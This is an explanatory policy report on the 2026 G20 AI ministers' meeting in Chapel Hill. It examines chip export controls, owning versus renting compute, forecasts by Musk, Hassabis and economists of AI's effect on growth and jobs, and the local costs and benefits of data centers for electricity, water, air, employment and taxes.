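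AI Frontiers argued a week after the order that the short-term harm to Europe was limited, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available and open models were only months behind. Chinese models reportedly did most of what Fable 5 could do, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, and American export controls could not restrict them. A country that relies on a Chinese model depends on a different foreign supplier, although nobody can withdraw a model that the country has already downloaded.

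June was also a mild test because the models had been out for three days, so hardly anyone could have built a service around them. Suddenly losing a model that hospitals or tax offices had used for two years would do much more damage, even if a replacement were nearly as good, because staff would have to test the replacement and rebuild their systems around it.

Cyberdefense is the clearest case where a model that is nearly as good may not be enough, since attackers might have the better one. Foreign users had to wait longer for Mythos models. AI Frontiers noted that the European Union obtained an earlier Mythos model about two months after American organizations first received it. When the government began to relax the June controls, a group of American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 first.

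The rules for foreign customers remain unclear. In June, OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen users of its new model, according to Ruwitch and Simon (2026), in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*. Altman recommended renting as a reasonable choice a little over two months after his company made this agreement. By the time of the Chapel Hill meeting, no lasting American restriction kept developers from selling to foreigners, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*. But in October the administration still had not published its framework for access to frontier models. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

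### What an owner still depends on

Owning a data center also does not free a country from American export controls. China, a G20 member, cannot buy the most advanced American chips, and Lutnick said during the Chapel Hill meeting that he saw no reason to change that. The controls reached two more members in November.

On November 19, 2026, a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security took effect. It requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department said it was worried that chips would be diverted from these five countries to others. Brazil and Indonesia belong to the G20.

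Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore put chips in São Paulo without a license, while a Brazilian company or ministry needs one. Eleven weeks after Huang told every country to build, the US government had made it easier for Brazilians to rent computing power in Brazil from an American company than to own the chips.

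The rule also restricts renting. It was meant to stop buyers from using data centers in third countries to get around existing limits on chip exports, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Suppliers now need a license to provide chips to a data center if they know it will supply significant computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, which date from 2022.

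These limits still apply after the sale, so an owner who later takes on large Chinese customers may need a license too. A national facility that is busy only half the time could sell its spare hours to help it break even, but the United States would have a say in who could buy them.

Nvidia has added conditions of its own. In early November it reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). The location checks it announced on November 30 apply to overseas "neoclouds", newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia would also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

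The software for these checks, Fleet Intelligence, estimates a chip's location from data its server sends and from the delay in communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a server that answers within two milliseconds cannot be more than a few hundred kilometers away, whatever address its owner has given.

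Being able to check a chip's location does not mean being able to switch it off. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). The November requirement covers companies that rent out chips, so it apparently would not apply to a government running a machine only for its own researchers. The more realistic danger for an owner is that Nvidia or the US government refuses its next order.

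The main security advantage of owning chips is that it gives a country time to respond if its supply is cut off. The June order took effect at once, and an order against a cloud service could cut off a country that rents chips just as quickly. Chips that a country already has would go on working for years after a ban on new ones, though some would fail and the rest would fall further behind the newest models. Huang left open how much a country should own, but this suggests owning enough to keep essential services running on a stored open-weight model until the country can find another supplier. For most countries, that would be far less than a gigawatt.

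AI Frontiers argued for building for a different reason. It said Europe should host data centers for American AI companies, which are short of compute, because Washington would then have a reason not to cut Europe off if those companies depended on European capacity. Anthropic's willingness to rent from a competitor shows how badly it needs chips. But the host has leverage only if it might take the capacity away, and doing so would scare off other tenants. Building enough capacity to matter would also take years, and the shortage may not last that long.

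### What some G20 members have chosen

The United States has the largest of the public programs considered here. Its Department of Energy is working with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle on Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. A smaller machine, Equinox, will have 10,000. Nvidia says the two together should deliver 2,200 exaflops of AI performance, or 2,200 billion billion operations per second. At the $55,000 to $110,000 per chip used in the example above, 110,000 chips would cost about $6 billion to $12 billion.

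This follows Huang's advice in full, but it offers other governments little guidance. The American government has authority over Nvidia, Oracle and the main model developers, so it can choose between owning and renting mostly on price. No foreign government can cut it off from Claude or refuse it an export license for Nvidia's designs, though it depends on factories in Taiwan to make the chips.

In February 2025 the European Commission also announced a €20 billion fund for four "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. By June 2026 the European Union had scaled its plans down, according to AI Frontiers, which blamed high energy costs, slow planning and divided capital markets for holding back construction in Europe. It also said that Meta alone would invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defense budget, yet still trailed OpenAI and Anthropic.

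Europe's experience supports Altman's position for now. European companies that needed compute in 2026 had to rent it, even if their governments hoped to own some later. The EU was not necessarily wrong to want its own facilities, since governments can partly fix the problems that caused the delays. But a country with less money and a weaker grid than the EU is unlikely to build faster.

India has combined the two approaches. In 2024 its government approved the IndiaAI Mission with a five-year budget of about 10,370 crore rupees, or roughly $1.2 billion, less than half of it for compute. Private operators install the chips in data centers in India, and the government subsidizes the price for researchers, startups and public bodies rather than aiming to own most of the chips itself. By late 2025 the program had about 38,000 chips available at an average of around 65 rupees, or 75 cents, per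 hour.

India's arrangement resembles Huang's approach in keeping the chips in the country, and Altman's in renting out computing power, here by the hour. The operators bear much of the risk that chips will sit idle or go out of date, though they presumably charge for it. Indian users also get computing power under Indian law without waiting for the state to build anything. The arrangement does nothing about chip supply, because the operators still have to import their processors.

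## What AI is expected to do for growth and jobs

Buying or renting computing power makes sense for a country only if AI makes its economy more productive. On September 1, Elon Musk told the ministers that AI would "probably increase the global economy by 20 to 30 per cent", or $20 trillion to $30 trillion per year, according to Bernama's *Musk Forecasts AI To Boost Global Economy By 20-30 Pct* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told them the same day that human-level AI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, TechCentral.ie reported. The next day, Jensen Huang addressed the main fear about such growth, that it will put people out of work.

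### Two readings of Musk's forecast

Musk's sentence could describe a one-time rise in output or growth at that rate every year, and news outlets reported it differently. Financial News' *Musk and Zuckerberg Appear at G20 Meeting, Urge AI Deregulation* (2026) reported that AI could enlarge the world economy by 20–30% annually. IANS (2026), an Indian news agency, applied "annually" only to the dollar figure, which suggests that the economy would become permanently 20–30% larger. The Standard's *Elon Musk says AI will add US30 trillion to global economy* (2026) reported that AI would add 20–30% to economic growth. Taken literally, that would only raise growth from about 3% a year to about 4%.

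The difference between the first two readings is enormous. Take 25%, the middle of Musk's range, and a period of ten years:

- **One-time rise:** output ends up 1.25 times as large as it would have been. That takes extra growth of 1.25<sup>1/10</sup> − 1, or about 2.3% a year.
- **Yearly growth:** output grows by 25% ten times over. It ends up 1.25<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.3, times as large.

Musk probably meant the one-time rise. His percentages and dollar amounts match if the world economy produces $100 trillion a year, a low but reasonable round number. With yearly growth of 25%, AI would add $25 trillion in the first year and about $186 trillion in the tenth, so a single range of dollars per year would make little sense. He also said that humanoid robots could make the gain ten times larger, according to The Standard. A one-time gain of that size would make the economy three or four times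 as large as it is now, while yearly growth at that rate would triple or quadruple output every year.

The reports give no date for the 20–30% gain, and the forecast means little without one. A 25% gain requires an extra 4.6% of growth a year over five years, but only 1.1% a year over twenty.

He was more specific about robots, predicting well over a billion humanoids in ten years, each producing five times as much as a human worker, IANS reported. Factories would have to build an average of 100 million a year, which is more than the number of cars made worldwide annually. The economist Ioana Marinescu has argued that AI is getting cheaper but robots remain expensive and hard to produce in large numbers, according to Fortune (2026).

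### Ten Industrial Revolutions

Hassabis has used his comparison before, in a podcast interview where he spoke of ten times the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, over a decade instead of a century, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. He did not say what the "ten times" measures, and the meaning of the comparison depends heavily on that.

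If the Industrial Revolution doubled income per person in a century, ten times that gain would make people 11 times as rich. Achieving this in a decade would take growth of about 27% a year. Ten doublings in a decade would make people 1,024 times as rich and take growth of 100% a year. The 27% figure is close to Musk's forecast if his number is read as yearly growth, and no large economy has sustained growth near that rate.

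Unlike Musk's forecast, Hassabis's depends on the invention of artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across the full range of mental work. He told the podcast that there was a very good chance of reaching it within five years, but that it still required advances in continuous learning, long-term planning and memory. His forecast is better read as a claim that AI could matter more than any earlier technology, rather than as a figure to use in a budget.

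### What economists expect

Economists' forecasts are much smaller but also vary widely. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) reviewed estimates of AI's effect on total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. Most of the studies covered the United States and assumed a one-time gain spread over about a decade. At the low end, Daron Acemoglu expected about 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year, while Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs expected about one point.

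The Bank then estimated how such gains would affect world growth from 2026 to 2039. It started from productivity growth of 0.8% a year without AI and added three different amounts. For the largest, it assumed that the whole world would match the fastest ten years of productivity growth on record in any economy. The table shows what the yearly gains add up to after ten years.

| Forecast | Extra growth per year (percentage points) | Extra output after ten years |
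|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| World Bank, middle of the estimates | 0.6 | 6% |
| World Bank, optimistic | 1.0 | 10% |
| World Bank, transformative | 1.9 | 21% |
| Musk, 25% once | 2.3 | 25% |
| Musk, 25% every year | 25 | About 830% |

Even on a modest reading, the gain Musk predicted is slightly larger than the World Bank's most extreme scenario, the "transformative" case, would produce in ten years. Over 14 years, that case adds about 30%, which covers his whole range. The Bank described its scenarios as upper bounds, partly because they assume that poor countries gain as much as rich ones.

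Much of economists' disagreement is about how much work AI will affect. The simplest way to estimate the savings is to multiply the share of work that AI makes cheaper by the percentage saved on that work. Studies of the United States put that share at 5–15% of tasks, according to the World Bank. One study of customer-support agents in the Philippines found that AI assistance raised their productivity by 15%, which cuts the labor needed per call by about 13%. If AI did the same for 5% of all work, total costs would fall by about 0.65% over the decade, close to Acemoglu's result.

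At the other end, some studies find productivity gains of 50%, which cut the labor needed by a third. Applied to 15% of work, that lowers costs by 5%, or about half a percentage point a year. Even if AI did that 15% of work for free, output would rise by only about 18%. To reach Musk's 25%, AI would have to cut the cost of about 60% of all work by a third.

That is possible, and the lowest estimates look too cautious as of late 2026. Acemoglu assumed that complex tasks would be hard to automate. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Anthropic has since used unreleased Claude models to find an algorithm that in theory solves some of the math problems behind two new encryption standards. If AI speeds up research in this way across many fields, it could raise productivity repeatedly, and an estimate based only on today's tasks would leave out most of the gain.

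But the slowest part of a process often limits the whole. Hassabis told the ministers that AI could cut drug development from years to weeks, according to Financial News. Trials would still take years, because doctors have to wait to see how patients fare. Slow work can also limit growth across an economy. As automated work gets cheaper, people spend more of their income on things that remain slow and expensive to provide, such as nursing. Economists call this Baumol's growth disease.

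Earlier technologies also took time. The World Bank noted that electricity added about 0.9 percentage points to annual productivity growth in Europe, but only after companies had spent decades redesigning their factories. Computers and the internet spread faster and added about half a point in the United States.

### The growth that has already arrived

AI is already affecting growth figures, mostly through spending on chips and buildings. In October the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast world growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after 3.5% in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). The IMF said the AI investment boom was offsetting some of the damage from the war in the Middle East. A one-time gain of 25% in world output, spread over ten years and added to the 2027 forecast, would bring annual growth to almost 6%.

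An investment boom is weak evidence for Musk's forecast, because building a data center adds to output even if nobody later does useful work with it. If a country imports the equipment, its output may not rise much at first. The IMF's *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026) found that American technology spending grew strongly in late 2025, but imports offset its effect on national output.

The gains are also going to fewer countries. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, reported that 32 countries accounted for 95% of global growth in the October forecast, down from 54 in April. The war explains part of this narrowing. The strongest economies made AI hardware and depended little on imported energy.

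The World Bank's figures give some reason to doubt Huang's advice to start with infrastructure in poorer countries. Low-income countries had less than 0.1% of the world's data center capacity in mid-2025, and only one in four of their people used the internet in 2022. Many more people there could benefit from a phone connection and a small model in their own language than from a large data center. The Bank gave the example of farmers using a chat app to identify crop diseases.

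### Huang's argument about tasks and purpose

Huang told the ministers it was "just nonsense" to think that AI would eliminate all jobs. "The tasks are going to be automated, but our jobs' purpose remain," he said, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Most economists don't predict the loss of all jobs. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs, for example, estimated that AI could displace about 9% of American workers, or 15 million people, over the next decade, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks, not jobs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

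Mujtaba's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Pushes Back on AI Job-Destruction Fears* transcribes an interview in which Huang had explained his reasoning more fully. He imagined that the United States needed a billion lines of code and employed 10 million developers to write them. If AI wrote the code, those jobs would seem to disappear. Huang thought they would not, for two reasons. First, writing code is a developer's task, but the purpose of the job is to solve problems. Second, if code became cheap, the country would want a trillion lines instead of a billion.

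The second reason matters more than the first. If AI takes over a share *s* of the hours in a job, and workers spend the time they save on the rest of it, each worker can do 1/(1 − *s*) times as much. Employers then need the same number of people only if demand grows by that factor. If it grows less, employment falls, possibly sharply, even though the purpose of the job survives. Demand has to grow by 43% if AI takes over 30% of the hours, double if it takes over half, and grow tenfold if it takes over 90%.

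In Huang's example, demand grows a thousandfold. Employment would therefore rise if AI made each developer less than a thousand times as productive, and fall if the gain were larger. Huang has accepted part of this. According to TechRadar's *You have to separate the task from the purpose of the job* (2026), he said at an Adobe conference that the outcome depended on whether demand for a job's purpose could grow and whether human judgment remained central.

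### Radiologists, vegetable choppers and payroll clerks

Huang's favorite example is radiology. He said hospitals had a large backlog of patients, so faster scans let them treat more people and hire more staff. The number of practicing radiologists in the United States grew by about 12% between 2010 and 2022, and researchers expect it to grow by another 26–40% by 2055. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. He later said he had spoken too broadly.

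The example refutes Hinton's prediction. It is weaker evidence that AI creates jobs, because half of those 12 years came before his prediction, and an aging population would need more scans even without AI. The range in the 2055 forecast depends on whether hospitals keep adding training positions, so the number of radiologists partly reflects decisions about how many to train.

Huang agrees that a job consisting mostly of one task is different. "If your job is just to chop vegetables, Cuisinart's gonna replace you," he told the podcast host Joe Rogan (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Nvidia's CEO says AI adoption will be gradual*). If a machine does the whole job, no increase in demand will bring the job back. Cheaper meals might attract more customers, and the restaurant might then hire waiters, but the person who chopped the vegetables would have to become a waiter or look for work elsewhere.

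Huang expects new occupations to appear, and suggested to Rogan that people might make clothes for robots. When Rogan asked whether robots could eventually do that too, Huang said they could, and that there would then be something else. That has been a good guess in the past, but it is little help in predicting how quickly the new work will arrive or who will get it.

Demand for payroll work does not grow when the work gets cheaper. A company with 500 employees needs 500 payslips a month whether each costs $10 or 10 cents to prepare. If AI lets one clerk do the work of two, the company needs half as many clerks, even though the purpose of the job, paying people correctly, has not changed.

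Customer support is probably closer to payroll than to radiology. People call a company when something goes wrong, and few will call more often just because answering costs the company less. If the Philippine agents' 15% productivity gain spread to all agents and the number of calls stayed the same, companies would need about 13% fewer agents. Companies could pass the savings on to customers, whose spending on other things would create other jobs. But the savings might go to an American bank's customers while workers in Manila lost their jobs.

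Musk's predictions would also undermine Huang's example of software. IANS reported that Musk told the ministers no human would be able to compete with AI in writing software by some point in 2027. Finding out what a client needs and deciding what to build are also tasks, and AI agents can take on some of them, so replying that writing software is only a task would not fully answer Musk. Huang's argument works best if AI gets very good at parts of jobs but not the rest, and he gave the ministers no reason to expect that.

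### What the job figures show

There was no sign of mass job losses from AI by early September 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez noted in his report on the Chapel Hill meeting. But Goldman Sachs had estimated earlier in the year that AI was helping to eliminate a net 11,000 American jobs a month in the most affected industries, including marketing, graphic design and customer service. Its previous estimate was about 16,000.

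At that rate, AI would remove about 132,000 jobs a year, less than 0.1% of the workforce. Briggs's forecast of 15 million displaced workers in ten years averages 1.5 million a year, more than 11 times as many. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because displaced workers may soon find other jobs and so not add to the net loss. Still, job losses would have to speed up a great deal for his forecast to come true.

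Goldman's figure depends on a guess about how many people those industries would have employed without AI, so nobody can observe it directly. Although national employment totals are easier to count, they are harder to interpret. The IMF noted in April that American employment was growing slowly even though the economy was strong. But the labor force was also growing more slowly, so employers had fewer new workers to hire. AI might have contributed to the slow employment growth, but the totals alone don't show whether it did.

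Layoffs that companies attribute to AI seem to be more direct evidence of its effect on jobs, but the companies' explanations may be unreliable. An executive may blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales, because investors like to hear that a company is becoming more efficient. Another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. Counts of layoffs also leave out new hiring, including the construction jobs that data centers create.

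Layoff counts miss people whom companies never hire. The World Bank cited early evidence that AI may be slowing hiring in some entry-level positions, and Goldman likewise found these jobs among the hardest hit. A company that stops recruiting graduates can shrink a department over several years without laying anyone off. Young people looking for a first job would therefore notice the effect before it appeared in layoff counts, and retraining programs for experienced workers would do little for them.

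Low business adoption helps explain why the effects are still small. In June the World Bank put the share of American firms using AI at less than one-fifth, so the effects, good and bad, could grow much larger as other firms follow. But in this figure, a bakery that writes advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that has reorganized its whole back office around AI. The figure also doesn't measure how many people work at each firm, or whether AI has made them more productive. The firms that adopted AI first may have had the most to gain from it, so later ones may see less benefit.

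The largest numbers in this debate usually describe exposure, meaning that AI could affect a job in some way. In October Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, called AI's effect on employment "a slow moving tsunami" and estimated that it would eventually affect about 40% of jobs worldwide, Kurtenbach reported. Her figure includes jobs that AI improves as well as those it downgrades or eliminates, so it is not a forecast of unemployment. She added that some of the impact was already visible.

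### How Altman and Amodei changed their forecasts

Two of the best-known warnings about AI and jobs came from executives whose companies sell AI. In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and that unemployment could reach 20%. Huang openly disagreed, and that July Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) presented the two men as opponents. Altman once said that even chief executives' jobs were not safe from AI.

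Altman and Amodei had both softened their views before the Chapel Hill meeting. Altman said in May 2026 that AI's rapid development would not lead to a global "jobs apocalypse". Amodei now says automation may expand people's responsibilities, and has called AI a multiplier of jobs.

They may have become more hopeful because the mass displacement they warned about had not appeared, although Amodei's original range of one to five years runs until May 2030 and the models are still improving. They also had a commercial reason to sound more hopeful, because fear of losing work has helped make AI unpopular. Amodei acknowledged in August that the industry faced a crisis of public trust. The earlier warnings may also have helped the companies by making their products sound powerful. Hiring data would be a better guide for ministers than either the warnings or the more hopeful statements.

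## What data centers bring and cost the places that host them

Much of the public's distrust of AI is directed at data centers, the part of the industry people can see and hear from their homes. Insurance Journal reported only a handful of protesters outside the Chapel Hill meeting on its first day. The next day, students, retired faculty and local residents marched across the university campus to the hotel, chanting "Stop data centers now!"

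Estimates of the crowd's size differ. ABC11's *Protesters gather outside Carolina Inn during G20 forum* (2026) put it at about 150, and the news agency AFP gave a range of 100 to 200. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported hundreds, as did Taylor's *UNC Students and Activists Protest AI-Focused G20 Event at the Carolina Inn* (2026). The protest lasted about two hours and moved along a street, so reporters may have counted at different times. The Assembly reported that police used dump trucks and metal barriers to push people back onto the sidewalk but arrested nobody.

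The protesters made as much noise as they could, to imitate the sound of a large data center. One student told Quiroz-Gutierrez that data centers pollute water and air. Melisande Timblin, a graduate of the university, said developers sell towns "a big lie" about jobs that last only as long as construction. A retired faculty member feared that pension funds would suffer if the boom collapsed. Others complained about things that had little to do with data centers, such as the license plate readers on campus. Some students had come only hoping to see the executives.

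### Opposition across the country

On July 18, 2026, opponents of data centers held 142 protests in 42 states, according to Reuters' *Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states* (2026). The protests were organized by HumansFirst, whose co-founder Amy Kremer once helped lead the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement. Many were small, with about a dozen people each in Atlanta and Tyler, Texas, and around 50 in the California desert. The total is therefore better evidence of how widely the opposition has spread than of how many people will turn out to protest.

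Polls are stronger evidence. In June, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that a third of Americans approved of the pace of construction and only 14% would support a data center for AI projects in their own community. Just before the Chapel Hill meeting, an Economist/YouGov poll found that two-thirds opposed building one in their local area.

North Carolina has 97 data centers, and dozens of its local governments have adopted moratoriums or tighter zoning rules. Laissle (2026) reported in *Lexington, Walnut Cove residents to join nationwide anti-data center protests* that residents of two of the state's counties planned to join the July protests. In Wake County, home to the state capital, Raleigh, a developer withdrew plans for a 250-megawatt campus of six buildings, each about 70 feet tall. The developer blamed delays from new zoning rules, but residents had also petitioned and protested, according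 to Rogelberg (2026).

Local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to figures from the research group Data Center Watch published by Fortune (2026). It blocked or stalled another $130 billion in projects in the first three months of 2026, The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) reported. These totals include both canceled projects and delayed ones that may still go ahead. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction began weeks later.

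Projects can also grow after a community has accepted them. Kubersky (2026) reports in *US citizens are ramping up pressure on data centers* that an activist in Frederick County, Maryland, had come to accept an Amazon data center before it expanded by about 1,000 acres beyond the original plans.

### Who pays for the electricity

David Sacks told the ministers that data centers, "if done right, bring electricity costs down, not up", because AI companies would generate new power. He conceded that prices could rise if the companies just plugged into the grid and competed with residents for power, ABC11 reported. Whether a town's prices rise or fall depends mostly on who pays for new power plants and lines.

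An electricity bill covers running costs such as fuel, which grow with use, and fixed costs such as plants and wires, which mostly don't. A new customer that uses spare capacity pays part of the fixed costs, so everyone else's share falls. If the customer needs new plants, fixed costs rise, and the utility may spread the increase across all customers.

Suppose a utility sells 3 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Its fixed costs are $120 million, or 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, and running costs add 6 cents. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays $1,000. Then a new data center starts drawing 114 megawatts around the clock, or about 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

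| What happens | Household's yearly bill |
|---|---|
| No data center | $1,000 |
| Spare capacity is enough; all customers share $8 million a year in new costs | $920 |
| The utility builds plants and lines for $60 million a year; all customers share the cost | $1,050 |
| The data center pays that $60 million itself, plus $12 million toward the existing system | $960 |
| All customers share the $60 million, and then the data center closes | $1,200 |

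If all customers share the new costs equally, bills fall as long as those costs stay below $40 million a year, or 4 cents for each kilowatt-hour the data center buys. The case in the last row is the worst for households, because they keep paying for plants they don't need. Some regulators now guard against this. In 2025 Ohio's utility commission approved rules requiring large new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they say they need, for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

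The example also leaves out changes in running costs. Many American utilities buy power in regional markets, where scarcity raises the price for every buyer, so a data center can raise its neighbors' bills even if it pays for its own connection. An increase of half a cent per kilowatt-hour would cost the household in the example another $50 a year.

Research supports both halves of Sacks's statement. In 2025 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle compared American states and found that growing demand had tended to hold electricity prices down between 2019 and 2024, because fixed costs were spread over more sales, as in the second row of the table. But the same year the independent monitor of PJM, the grid that serves about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, found that existing and expected data centers accounted for $9.3 billion of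 the $14.7 billion a year that PJM's customers pay power plants to be available. PJM was running short of spare capacity, and places in that position are a better guide to how the next wave of data centers will affect prices.

Sacks was too optimistic about companies that bring their own power. A data center that generates all its own electricity and uses all of it barely changes its neighbors' bills. To lower those bills, it has to sell its neighbors cheap surplus power or help pay for the shared grid. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, set a looser condition, saying operators should "build, bring or buy" their power. A company that buys the output of an existing plant leaves less power for everyone else.

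### Musk's warning of a power shortage

Elon Musk told the ministers that the consensus was for "a significant power shortfall next year" of at least 15 gigawatts. He reasoned that the supply of AI chips grows by 40–50% a year, while the power available outside China grows by only 10–20%, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn's *G20峰会上，科技大佬盯上AI基建“电力”和“人力”瓶颈* (2026).

Musk's figures are consistent with each other. If the chips' demand for power and the supply available to them both started at 50 gigawatts, and each grew at the middle of Musk's range, demand would exceed supply by 15 gigawatts within a year. But companies are unlikely to keep buying chips that they can't switch on. Some of the predicted gap would therefore become postponed orders, and the rest would be chips waiting for a connection, rather than blackouts.

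Grid forecasts partly support the warning. In December 2025, PJM held an auction to secure enough power plants for the year starting in June 2027, and ended up 6.6 gigawatts short of its reliability target. It wanted a reserve of about 20% above expected peak demand and got about 15%. That is probably enough in a normal summer but leaves less room for a heat wave in which several plants fail. The same month, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, forecast that summer peak demand would rise by 224 gigawatts over ten years. Such forecasts may be too high, because developers often ask several utilities to supply the same project.

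Musk was right that power is getting tight and roughly right about when, at least for the largest American grid. His figure of 15 gigawatts is harder to confirm. The shortage he described is also good for his business. He said that Google and Anthropic rent computing power from SpaceX because it builds its own power plants.

Much of the problem comes in a small number of hours, because grids have to be big enough for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings and have capacity to spare the rest of the time. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that American grids could serve 76 gigawatts of new demand without new power plants if the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly consumption at the busiest times. The estimate leaves out bottlenecks in the power lines, which can be severe locally. Still, it suggests that a government short of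 power should ask data centers to use less at peak times before deciding it can't host them.

### Water and air

Nationally, data centers use little water for cooling. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that they consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, roughly half of what American public water systems supply in one day. Generating their electricity used about 12 times as much. A cooling system that saves water by using more electricity may therefore only move the water use to where the power is generated.

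The effect on one town can be far larger. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021, a figure that became public only after a legal fight over records. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, the legislature's audit commission, JLARC, found in 2024 that most data centers used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more. The cooling design explains most of the difference, so a town can ask about it before approving a project.

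Reuters reported that a data center proposed in Imperial County, California, could use 260 million gallons of Colorado River water a year. That is about as much as 2,400 average American households use, but less than 0.03% of the river entitlement held by the county's irrigation district, which mostly supplies farms. A small desert town that relies on its own wells might not be able to spare that much.

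How much a data center pollutes the air depends on whether it makes its own electricity. Most keep diesel generators for emergencies and rarely run them. JLARC estimated that the generators in Northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers, produced about 4% of the region's nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

Musk's xAI installed gas turbines for daily use at its Colossus site in Memphis, and ran turbines there for about a year before the county permitted 15 of them in July 2025. University of Tennessee researchers who analyzed satellite data for Time magazine found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels around the site had risen by 79%. That figure does not measure how much xAI added to what residents usually breathe, because peaks can jump while averages barely move, and there is other industry nearby. But it does show that when AI companies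 follow the advice to bring their own power, they can protect neighbors' electricity bills while making their air worse.

### Construction work and permanent jobs

Mark Zuckerberg told the ministers that the build-out would require "hundreds of thousands and maybe millions of jobs" in the skilled trades, according to the Jamaica Observer (2026). He said that Meta could not find enough carpenters and electricians for its own sites.

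JLARC found that a typical data center in Virginia had about 1,500 workers on site at the height of construction and about 50 once it opened, roughly half of them contractors. At that rate, the six buildings planned in Wake County would have employed about 300 people on 190 acres.

These figures allow a rough test of Zuckerberg's forecast. If developers finished the 3,000 or so data centers now planned or under way in the United States over ten years, and each took two years to build, about 600 would be under construction at a time. At 1,500 workers each, they would employ 900,000 people. That estimate is generous because a site has its full workforce for only part of the two years and many planned projects will never go ahead, but the largest AI campuses need several times as many workers as a typical building. Hundreds of thousands of jobs is a reasonable forecast, while millions would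 require a much faster or larger build-out.

The same 3,000 data centers would have about 150,000 permanent jobs in total, so Timblin was right that most of the work ends when construction does. Electricians can move on to the next site, but the town may have expanded its housing and schools for people who then leave.

Some of the construction jobs also go to people who would have been working anyway. If electricians are as scarce as Zuckerberg said, a data center hires many of them away from other work. That raises their wages, but also the cost of building houses and hospitals nearby. Host towns have little control over AI's wider effect on employment.

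### Taxes

For most towns, tax revenue is a better reason to accept a data center than jobs are. Loudoun County in Northern Virginia has the highest concentration of data centers in the world, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the county has lowered its residential property tax rate every year for a decade. JLARC estimates that data centers provide almost a third of local revenue there. They add few schoolchildren and little traffic, so the county keeps most of the taxes they pay.

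Loudoun is an unusually favorable case. It attracted the industry early, thanks to its network connections, and it can tax the computers inside the buildings as well as the land. But revenue from the computers falls as they lose value. Suppose a county charges 4% a year on the value of equipment, and a company installs $1 billion worth. The county collects $40 million in the first year, but only $20 million once the equipment has lost half its value. It then depends on the company to buy new chips, so it takes a risk if it builds a school expecting the first year's revenue to continue.

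Many states also give up revenue to attract data centers, usually by exempting their equipment from sales tax. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites research by the campaign group Good Jobs First showing that the cost of the exemption in Texas is approaching a projected $3.3 billion, about $100 per resident. That figure overstates the loss if some of the companies would have built elsewhere without the exemption. JLARC tried to allow for this in Virginia and estimated that the state recovered 48 cents of each dollar it gave up.

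The same data center can therefore raise revenue for its county and reduce it for the state. Loudoun collects property tax, while taxpayers across Virginia pay for the exemption, including those in places with no data centers. States also compete by offering tax breaks for projects that would have gone ahead somewhere in the country anyway, and the companies keep the money. G20 governments that compete for data centers could easily lose revenue the same way.

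### From Trump's post to the midterm elections

In his post on the eve of the meeting, President Trump called opponents of data centers "backwards and poor" and, in a phrase quoted by Axios, urged the country to "let Data Reign". This is consistent with Kratsios's explanation that a data center is "a community decision", since a president can let towns decide and still insult those that refuse, but Kratsios's version was much easier to defend to voters.

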